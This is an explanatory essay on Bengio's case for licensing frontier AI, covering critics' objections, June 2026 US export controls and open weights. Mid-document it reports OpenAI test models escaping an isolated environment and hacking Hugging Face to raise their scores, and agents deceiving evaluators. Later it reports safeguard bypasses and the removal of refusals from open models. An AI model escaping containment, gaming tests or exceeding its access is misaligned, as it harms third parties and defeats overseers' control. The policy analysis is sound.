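# Yoshua Bengio's case for licensing frontier AI and building public-interest labs

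## The 2023 proposal to license the most powerful AI systems

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Since 2023 he has argued that governments should control who may build and handle frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. He also argues that it is too dangerous to let private companies competing for customers and investment lead its development.

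Bengio made the case in two texts. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, explains the danger and proposes a network of nonprofit labs to defend against it. *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, covers regulation and public research. It is a revised transcription of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The concrete measures come from that testimony, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the other two witnesses that day were the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would need a license.

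Bengio wants governments to require both licenses and registration. A license is government permission that a company or person must hold before developing, releasing or handling a powerful AI system. Registration is weaker because it only requires them to tell the government about a system, not to get its permission.

### Why he expects competing companies to fall short on safety

The argument starts from a problem in economics. When one party hires another, their contract cannot cover every circumstance, so a competent contractor can follow its letter while defeating its purpose. For example, couriers paid for each parcel marked as delivered on time may mark parcels that are still in the van.

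Bengio told the Senate that setting a goal for an AI system is very much like writing such a contract. Misalignment is the gap between what people intend the system to do and what it actually pursues. Making the system more capable does not close the gap, because how well a system pursues a goal is separate from which goal it pursues. A cleverer Party B may understand what A wanted and still exploit the loophole. People usually fix loopholes after someone has used them, which is tolerable when the result is a chatbot that insults a customer. Bengio worries that with a superhuman system, the first exploited loophole could already cause irreparable harm.

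In the essay Bengio sorts the harms by who is out of line with whom:

- Someone uses AI deliberately as a weapon, for instance for fraud, election manipulation, cyberattacks or bioweapons. The operator is at odds with society.
- Someone causes harm with AI without meaning to, as when a system discriminates against women or people of color. The AI is at odds with its operator.
- People lose control of a system, typically because it has a strong goal of preserving itself. It is then at odds with the operator and society both.

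An AI system can come to avoid shutdown even if no one programmed it to, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the system is still running. Bengio calls a powerful AI that pursues harmful goals a "rogue AI", whether or not a person intended those goals, so the term covers deliberate misuse as well as loss of control.

Bengio explains why companies would not deal with this themselves when he argues that his proposed labs should be nonprofit. Investors expect rising revenue and push for market share, and some safety measures directly reduce revenue. An AI that cannot act on its own is safer, he writes, but it has far fewer commercial uses. Competitors also have reason to keep discoveries to themselves, which slows work on defenses. He gives no figures for what companies were spending on safety, so his argument is only about incentives. Companies do have some incentive to prevent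 harm, because one whose product hurts people loses customers and faces lawsuits. That pressure probably works for ordinary harms, but it looks much weaker for catastrophic ones, where the damage would exceed anything the company could pay and would fall mainly on people who had never dealt with it.

The premise that AI could cause a catastrophe was disputed at the time. LeCun, then at Meta, publicly disagreed with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk that Bengio and Hinton signed, and the essay concedes that there was no consensus on the most extreme risks. Bengio's later paper, *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024), cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The rest, around half or more, put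 the chance lower.

Bengio replies that disagreement among experts is itself a reason for caution. In the testimony he borrows the journalist Kelsey Piper's comparison to a plane, which nobody would let take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. The comparison is fair within limits, but in the essay he goes further and calls even "the tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe unacceptable. Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost every policy, including licensing, which he thinks carries dangers for democracy. The case for licensing requires only that the risk be large enough, and soon enough, to justify the burden of checking. In comments to the US National AI Advisory Committee, Bengio gave rough estimates of one to three years for direct threats from misuse and perhaps as little as five for loss of control, "with great uncertainty".

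### Four factors and the measures that go with them

AI can cause major harm only if several conditions hold at once, and Bengio groups these conditions into four factors that governments can influence. He gives his measures in one long list and mostly leaves readers to match them to the factors, which is easy for most of the measures.

- Access is about who can work with powerful systems, and under what rules. Very few people may fly a passenger jet or hold a national security clearance, he points out, and the selection reduces accidents. Licenses for companies and for individual people belong here. So does a limit on who may obtain the source code and the trained model itself: past "a critical threshold of competency", license holders only. That would end the free publication of such models, which is a dispute of its own.
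- Misalignment calls for evidence about how a system behaves. Developers would have to document their process and safety analysis before training, before deployment and continuously afterwards, and independent auditors would check it. Governments would ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". Bengio also wanted strict requirements or bans on methods that risk giving a system goals of its own, and he named reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Leading developers were already using that method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, so this item, enforced as a ban, would have cut into existing practice.
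- Raw intellectual power depends on algorithms, data and computation. The main measure is registration for systems trained with more than a specified amount of computation, a compute threshold. Regulators would also keep track of the datasets, to tell specialized systems from general ones, and ethics boards would review research that could bring rapid advances.
- Scope of actions is what the system can reach. An AI that controls weapons can do more damage than one that runs a building's heating. Here he proposes limits on the use of the internet and other tools, automated screening of dangerous requests, and a registered human being behind each social media account.

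He wanted criminal law behind the prohibitions, and scrutiny beyond what the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries face.

### One model taken through the rules

Bengio named no figure for the compute threshold, so a worked example has to supply one. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes

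6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26, the figure President Biden chose for a reporting duty in an executive order of October 2023. The developer can do this calculation before buying any computing time. The total is 20% over the threshold, so the developer registers. The government then knows that the system is coming, but it can't stop the system just for exceeding the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would not have had to register, although few users would notice the difference between the two models.

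The license is harder to apply because Bengio ties it to "highly capable systems", and nobody can measure the ability of a model that does not yet exist. A regulator would have to license the company in advance, based on its plans and record, or use the compute figure as a stand-in for ability. Either could work, but Bengio does not choose between them in his testimony. A licensed company's relevant staff would also need licenses, and the company could pass the trained model only to other license holders.

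Independent experts then audit the model by reading the documentation, testing the system and deciding whether it is convincingly safe. Bengio said in 2023 that no advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control, so a strict auditor would have to fail this model and all its rivals. The license would then amount to a moratorium until somebody invents a better test. A lenient auditor would pass the model on the best evidence available, and the public would get documentation and some testing, but not proof of safety. The scheme's severity depends almost entirely on this standard of evidence, which the testimony leaves to future regulators.

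*Taking control*, another proposal from 2023, set clearer limits. It would require companies above a compute threshold to show "affirmative evidence of safety", and would ban anyone from training a model above a higher global cap. Both limits are measured in computation, which makes them enforceable but also means they become outdated.

A fixed computation threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the requirement halved every year (an assumed rate, for illustration), a system as capable as the one above would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations after three years and would escape registration. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, ordinary companies with unremarkable products cross the threshold. Design choices can also lower the count. Many large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and if the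 one above used a tenth, its total would drop to 1.2 × 10^25 at the same advertised size. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

Bengio saw the general problem and asked for "extremely agile" rules. He pointed to a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which put broad objectives in the law and left the details to regulation that officials could update. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. The approach still seems right for a compute threshold, though it gives officials a good deal of discretion over whom the rules cover.

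### Who would hold the licenses

Limiting access leaves the technology in fewer hands, a problem Bengio openly acknowledges. In the testimony he asks how governments can regulate access without concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies". He is blunter in the essay two months later, writing that licensing requirements and restrictions on open-source release could themselves damage democracy. With only a few corporations at the frontier, he argues, whoever controls the few permitted labs "may wield dangerously excessive power".

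Bengio said in his testimony that a "substantial fraction" of the licensed organizations should be bound to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding, objectives that serve the global public good, or both.

This condition is not enough as it stands, because it is based on the number of organizations, and some have more power in AI than others. If four of ten license holders were nonprofits with a public mission and the other six were companies that owned 95% of the computing power, the condition would be met but hardly anything would change. Spreading benefits is also different from sharing control, since a company could give away medicines that its AI discovered and still decide alone what to train next. The term "public funding" is loose enough that a private company with a large government grant might qualify. A legislature can impose a license requirement in one session, but a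 lab able to work at the frontier takes years and a great deal of money to build, so the first license holders would almost certainly be the existing companies.

The government gains power too, since it issues the permits. Bengio warns in the essay that governments might exploit AI for military or economic dominance, or against political opponents at home, and a licensing office would be a convenient tool for that. Free-market critics' main complaint is that the office might instead come to serve the companies it licenses, which economists call regulatory capture.

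A law could strengthen the condition by reserving a share of computing power, rather than a share of permits, for public-interest labs. It could also require those labs to have the independence that Bengio describes in the essay, where he calls their mission and governance "crucial elements" of the plan. His safeguard against concentrated power is the second proposal, the network of nonprofit labs, and he warned about licensing without them.

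### From the *Science* paper to the Security Council

The next version was more cautious. In 2023 Bengio had listed licenses among the measures that governments could already enact. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) reserved them for future systems, writing that governments "must be prepared to license" exceptionally capable ones. They also called for access controls and legal liability. The long list of co-authors, from Berkeley to Tsinghua University in Beijing, may partly explain the caution about licensing.

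By late 2025, Bengio's public emphasis was no longer on licensing. In *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*, Hersey (2025) reports that he told a London audience that governments should make developers more transparent about how they manage risk, with the EU's AI Act as a possible model. In December, Bengio's essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) listed three new categories of catastrophic risk: concentration of power among strong actors, destructive chaos from weak ones, and loss of control.

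In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, inside what it called a "highly isolated environment". According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models had access to one internal service for downloading approved software. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach other OpenAI systems and then the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers.

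In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security failure, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

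This closely resembles the contract comparison. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, but the models pursued the score and found a loophole that nobody had thought to close. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* likewise treats the incidents as misalignment. They fit his account of loss of control less completely, because the models were reportedly trying to cheat on a test, showed no sign of resisting shutdown, and did limited immediate damage. The incidents are therefore strong evidence for the mechanism he described in 2023, but much weaker evidence that it would cause harm on the scale he fears.

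They also bear on when a license should apply. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved were still in research and testing, and that no outsider had access to them. A license required only for release would have prevented nothing. With registration, the government would have known that such a model existed. A license to develop, with conditions on how the company contains and monitors a model during tests, might have helped, because Booth found no law governing the security of such internal use, and OpenAI did not by default monitor the system it used for evaluations. The law also did not require OpenAI to report what happened. California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

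Bengio raised these events at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France convened the meeting, the Council's first devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* again proposes that governments license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, this time without the reservations of 2024. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and again that it is safe to deploy, which closes the gap between development and release. They would also have to report all security incidents, with no minimum number of deaths, and carry liability insurance.

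The insurance requirement was not in the testimony, which mentioned liability only as one incentive among others. It gives a regulator some help in deciding how safe is safe enough, which the 2023 scheme left open. An insurer with its own money at stake has to price the risk, so a careless developer pays more or cannot get cover. This should work tolerably for damage on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it cannot work for a global catastrophe, because no insurer could pay the claim. The nuclear industry had a smaller version of the same problem, and American law has capped operators' liability since 1957. Insurance can supplement the proof of safety but would not replace it.

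Some people still distrusted such warnings. A week before the speech, Barrett (2026) had described technology executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*. Bengio told the Council that he understood the distrust, but said independent experts had documented and validated the agents' behavior. This is a good answer to doubts about the incidents, but it gives less support to predictions of extinction, which no incident can confirm in advance. His forecast of one to three years for misuse is better supported. Barrett himself mentions a September 2026 report by Anthropic on criminals and state-backed groups using its models to design bombs and pathogens.

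In the speech, Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. He said the race is "the product of choices" and that the companies could slow down, although nobody should count on it. This seems to conflict with his 2023 essay, in which he argued that commercial pressure pushes even well-meaning companies to take less care. Licensing helps reconcile the two because it binds every competitor in a country, so no company there loses ground to a domestic rival by being careful. It does not bind rivals abroad, so he also asked for international agreement. He named the concentration of power as one of three global threats, but did not repeat his 2023 condition that a substantial fraction of license holders work for the public good.

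## Industry and free-market objections, and the American controls of June 2026

Two months before Bengio testified, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the same Senate subcommittee for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said something similar, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*. Critics took this as a warning, because companies asking for a license they would need themselves presumably expected to gain from it.

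### Regulatory capture

The investor Marc Andreessen made that argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers wanted the ban because it would make them rich. In AI, he argued, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are executives who want a cartel that the government protects from startups and open-source rivals. He cited American banking as a precedent, since reformers after 2008 set out to curb the banks that were "too big to fail", which then grew much larger. Andreessen also had a stake in the question, because his firm invests in AI startups.

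Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. Suppose the audits and paperwork for a license cost $20 million. That would add 1% to the costs of a company spending $2 billion on a model, but it would take half the money of a startup with $40 million. The licensing agency would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies or might want to later.

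The industry was divided, however. In 2023, IBM urged Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than create a licensing regime. LeCun, at Meta, which let others download its models, opposed licensing and accused rivals of seeking regulatory capture under the guise of safety. Each company's position suited its business, which is a reason to discount the opponents' arguments as well as the supporters'.

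OpenAI had changed its position by May 2025, when Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. This counts against the simplest version of Andreessen's theory, since the leading incumbent had stopped asking for the rule that was supposed to benefit it. But a company can still profit from a rule it no longer wants, so the risk of capture remains.

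The best reply is that regulatory capture depends on how a law is written. A high threshold would exempt most startups, and Bengio wanted a substantial fraction of license holders to serve the public. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he adds that regulators could have private nonprofits compete to design better safety tests, and that governments could force AI companies to seat independent scientists and civil society on their boards. These measures would help, but a threshold doesn't protect startups that want to compete at the frontier, the competitors incumbents have most reason to fear.

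### Whether new technology should need permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to requiring permission in advance. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up his view that AI experiments should proceed unless there is a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses. People also tend to blame regulators for accidents but not for useful products that never appeared.

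Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Willison (2026), argues that every week of delay also costs developers money, because a new model earns good margins for only a few months before competitors catch up. Ball has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

Thierer's rule has an exception for serious threats, so he and Bengio mostly disagree about how much evidence should trigger it, and when. Punishing abuses afterwards works when society can recover from the first one. Bengio points to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. American officials had kept it off the US market by refusing to approve it. He also notes that laws and treaties take years to set up, so a government that waits for a concrete threat may act too late.

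The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 probably meets Thierer's condition for rules on how companies contain systems during testing. It gives less support to licensing every powerful model, because most have done nothing comparable.

### Whether a license could work

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on practical grounds. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. Governments would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $2.3 million seven years later.

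They also estimated that Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of the time, could be trained for under $1 million. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices Narayanan and Kapoor give, which range from $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between about $800,000 and nearly $2.3 million. Their estimate is right only toward the low end of that range, but many organizations could afford even the high end.

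They therefore conclude that a license would gain a few years at most and do harm in the meantime. If thousands of applications run on the same few models, one security flaw affects all of them, and a handful of companies decide what chatbots may say.

Calling a license unenforceable is in some tension with saying that it would shut out competitors, though both could be true if it kept out law-abiding companies but not criminals. That worry is fair for models that are cheap to train, but less so at the frontier, where developers need large numbers of advanced chips from very few suppliers. Bengio suggests building chips that run only approved code. He concedes that this would fail if training became cheaper by several orders of magnitude, or if someone stole a finished model. He wants several layers of protection and considers any reduction in the probability of catastrophe worthwhile.

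Kapoor and Narayanan's newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, proposes resilience instead. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defenses work wherever an attack comes from, but they take time to build, so even a short delay in the spread of a dangerous ability has some value. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that pre-release evaluations could help defenders prepare. However, their proposal deals mainly with misuse and would help less against a system that its own developer can't control.

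Their warning about escalation is harder to answer. They argue that to keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then online access to capable ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and Bengio's testimony sets no limit. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. The government later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

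Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A license passed by a legislature would do the first two, while the American controls of June 2026 did all three.

### The argument from China

Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, and his argument has influenced policy. President Trump put off an executive order on AI testing because he did not want to threaten America's lead, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the White House cut a planned 90-day review to 30 days after industry leaders made the same argument.

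In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that China was about six months behind, so a 90-day delay would use up half the lead and a 30-day delay a sixth. These figures are upper limits for a review before release, because the developer can work on its next model while it waits. Bengio's license would also apply before training, when a delay would hold up development.

At the Security Council, Bengio answered that the race is a choice. He had earlier called the rivalry a "tragic dilemma" for people who, like him, prefer democracies to autocracies. He argues that if either country loses control of a superhuman system, it won't matter which political system people preferred. That gives both governments a reason to cooperate on safety, and he thinks they can do safety research alongside work on capabilities. The argument is good on loss of control, which both countries have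 an interest in preventing, but it is a much weaker answer to the fear of a Chinese military advantage from AI that works as intended. To address that fear, Bengio needs a treaty that each side can verify, and he admits that software is easy to hide.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Trump signed the shortened order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) ruled out using these provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

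On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

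On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

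The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the bypass amounted to a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable alone took little away from attackers.

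On 26 June the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved organizations. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the list was secret, nobody could apply to join it, and OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

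### Licensing without a licensing law

Observers with very different politics called this de facto licensing, in which developers need permission in practice though no law requires a license. Ball argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the main problem was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a licensing regime might be necessary but calls this "the worst version of one", because it was arbitrary and came after release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the progressive Center for American Progress points to a pattern in which the government punished one company, a second then held back its model on request, and officials cleared that model for wide release in July. The administration reportedly finished its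 voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

The controls differed from Bengio's design on most points, and on appeals his design has a gap:

| | Bengio's design in 2023 | Controls of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New legislation, backed by criminal law | Existing export control law |
| Published criteria | Clear, mandatory standards that regulators update | None |
| Independent audit | Required | None required; a Commerce Department center tested the safeguards |
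| Appeal | Not specified | No procedure announced; a customer sued |
| Who decides | National regulators, applying global minimum standards | The commerce secretary |

The legal basis for the controls was weak. Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring a license for particular exports, such as chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. One provision that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied the controls to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export.

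Commerce could argue that rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, so access gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a stretch. People can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat showing such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. No court ruled before the government withdrew the controls.

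The government may have had good security reasons for the controls, but it published no criteria, so Anthropic had no standard to meet and the public could not tell whether the motive was caution or revenge. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court.

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, his administration used a 2018 statute to take a model off the market. This bears out the free-market critics' fear of discretionary power, but it also undermines an assumption behind much of their case, that developers can release what they like if there is no licensing law. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, describes businesses responding by looking for alternatives to American models and finding that the most capable open ones were Chinese.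 This suggests that unpredictable decisions about which models are permitted can damage the American lead that opponents of licensing want to protect.

After the controls, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a standard for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is. It hopes the work will help form the basis of industry-wide rules. These companies know the subject well, but they are also incumbents, so their role creates an opening for regulatory capture.

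The American controls of June 2026 did not test a statutory license. The government applied them to one company, after release and under a law written for other purposes, and dropped them after 18 days. They did not show whether published standards and independent auditors would have caught a real danger, or whether a permanent agency would have come to favor the companies. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that drug-style approval is a poor fit for frontier AI if applied simplistically. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that due process would require the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Bengio's design does not address that, and a developer would need to know it before appealing.

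### The bills in Congress

The proposals in Congress mostly stop short of a license. The FRONTIER Act relies on audits and reporting, so the government would learn about dangers without having to approve each model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Bengio, proposed a licensing body in 2023. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would instead make developers submit advanced systems for government testing before release. This is closer to a license than the FRONTIER Act, because developers that refused testing could not release their systems. But the bill sets no score that a system must reach, so the government could not reject a model for a bad result.

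Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. Both will lapse when its term ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

After the June letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. In October, Politico published the company's confidential draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

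Anthropic's draft includes the independent decision-maker that was missing in June, but it would require the government to show that a system is about to cause a catastrophe, whereas Bengio would require developers to show that their systems are safe. The order against Fable would almost certainly have failed Anthropic's test, and an order against a far more dangerous model might also fail if nobody yet understood its risks.

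## Open weights and the limits of a national license

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone because it ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can do that to an open-weights model, whose developer has published its trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify.

### What publishing the weights allows

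A trained model is a very large file of numbers, with a fairly short program to run it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model takes a server with several expensive chips, but anyone can rent such a server by the hour, without Z.ai learning what they use the model for.

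Developers of closed models usually protect them by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can leave out the screening programs and train away the refusals. The retraining takes little computation, because computation grows with the number of tokens. If a model was originally trained on 20 trillion tokens, retraining it on 10 million takes one two-millionth of the original computation, which is below any plausible compute threshold.

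A developer that finds a problem after releasing a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies or close the accounts of people who misuse them. The same is true if the weights are stolen, so a license to hold a powerful model would also have to require strong security.

Bengio's proposed license would stop developers from publishing models above a certain level of ability, which he did not specify. It would also cover possession, so a company that downloaded such a model to answer customers' emails would need a license too.

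### The case for openness

Open-source critics share Bengio's fear of concentrated power but think his license would lead to that concentration. LeCun wrote in October 2023 that Bengio and Hinton were giving ammunition to companies lobbying against open AI research. If the lobbying succeeded, he predicted, a few companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe in itself. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever controlled the assistants would have great influence over what people believed.

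In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, compared AI models to computers or pen and paper, which nobody can make safe for every possible use. He concluded that governments should regulate what people do with models. He also argued that people with full access to a powerful model would have far more power than people who could only use products built on it. He thought licensing would make that difference permanent and give ambitious people a strong reason to seize control of the few licensed developers.

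In October 2023, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which LeCun also signed. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks but said that closed models do too, and that public scrutiny generally makes technology safer.

Much of the industry took up these arguments on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories and Microsoft's has about 270, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models of similar ability to those of attackers, who will use advanced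 AI in any case. They asked Congress and the administration to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups and researchers get computing power.

Many of the signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and many of the startups build products on models that someone else paid to train. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI and Google signed, because their best models are closed, although signing did not oblige either company to publish anything.

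The argument about power is partly right. Businesses that relied on Fable lost it overnight in June, whereas a business with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. Having a copy protects people against arbitrary decisions by governments as well as companies. But open weights spread the ability to use and adapt a model much more than the ability to create the next one. Frontier training remains very expensive, and Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, asks who will pay for it. Some American companies accuse open developers of training on the answers of closed models. If that is true, Artzi writes, open models largely rely on spending by closed developers.

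Open weights also give outsiders less to inspect than open-source software does, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code line by line. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues for fully open-source models rather than open-weight ones. Even without the training data, though, published weights let researchers run experiments that a closed developer might not allow.

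### How much harm an open model adds

Nearly any useful technology helps some criminals, so the fact that an open model could help one does not settle much. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed looking at marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Their test has six steps. Here it is applied to a criminal gang that uses GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital:

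1. Identify the threat. The gang has modest technical skills and wants to break into the hospital's network, lock its records and demand a ransom.
2. Work out the existing risk. Gangs already do this with stolen passwords and tools they buy from other criminals, and they could use an older open model.
3. Look at the existing defenses. Backups, software updates and network monitoring stop some attacks, but many hospitals depend on old equipment that is hard to update.
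4. Estimate what the new model adds. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but did not work against safeguarded Claude models. The gang therefore gains skills that it would otherwise have had to hire.
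5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. The hospital's software suppliers can use the same model to find flaws first, but the hospital still has to install the repairs.
6. State the uncertainties. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, and simulated attacks do not show how many real ones will follow.

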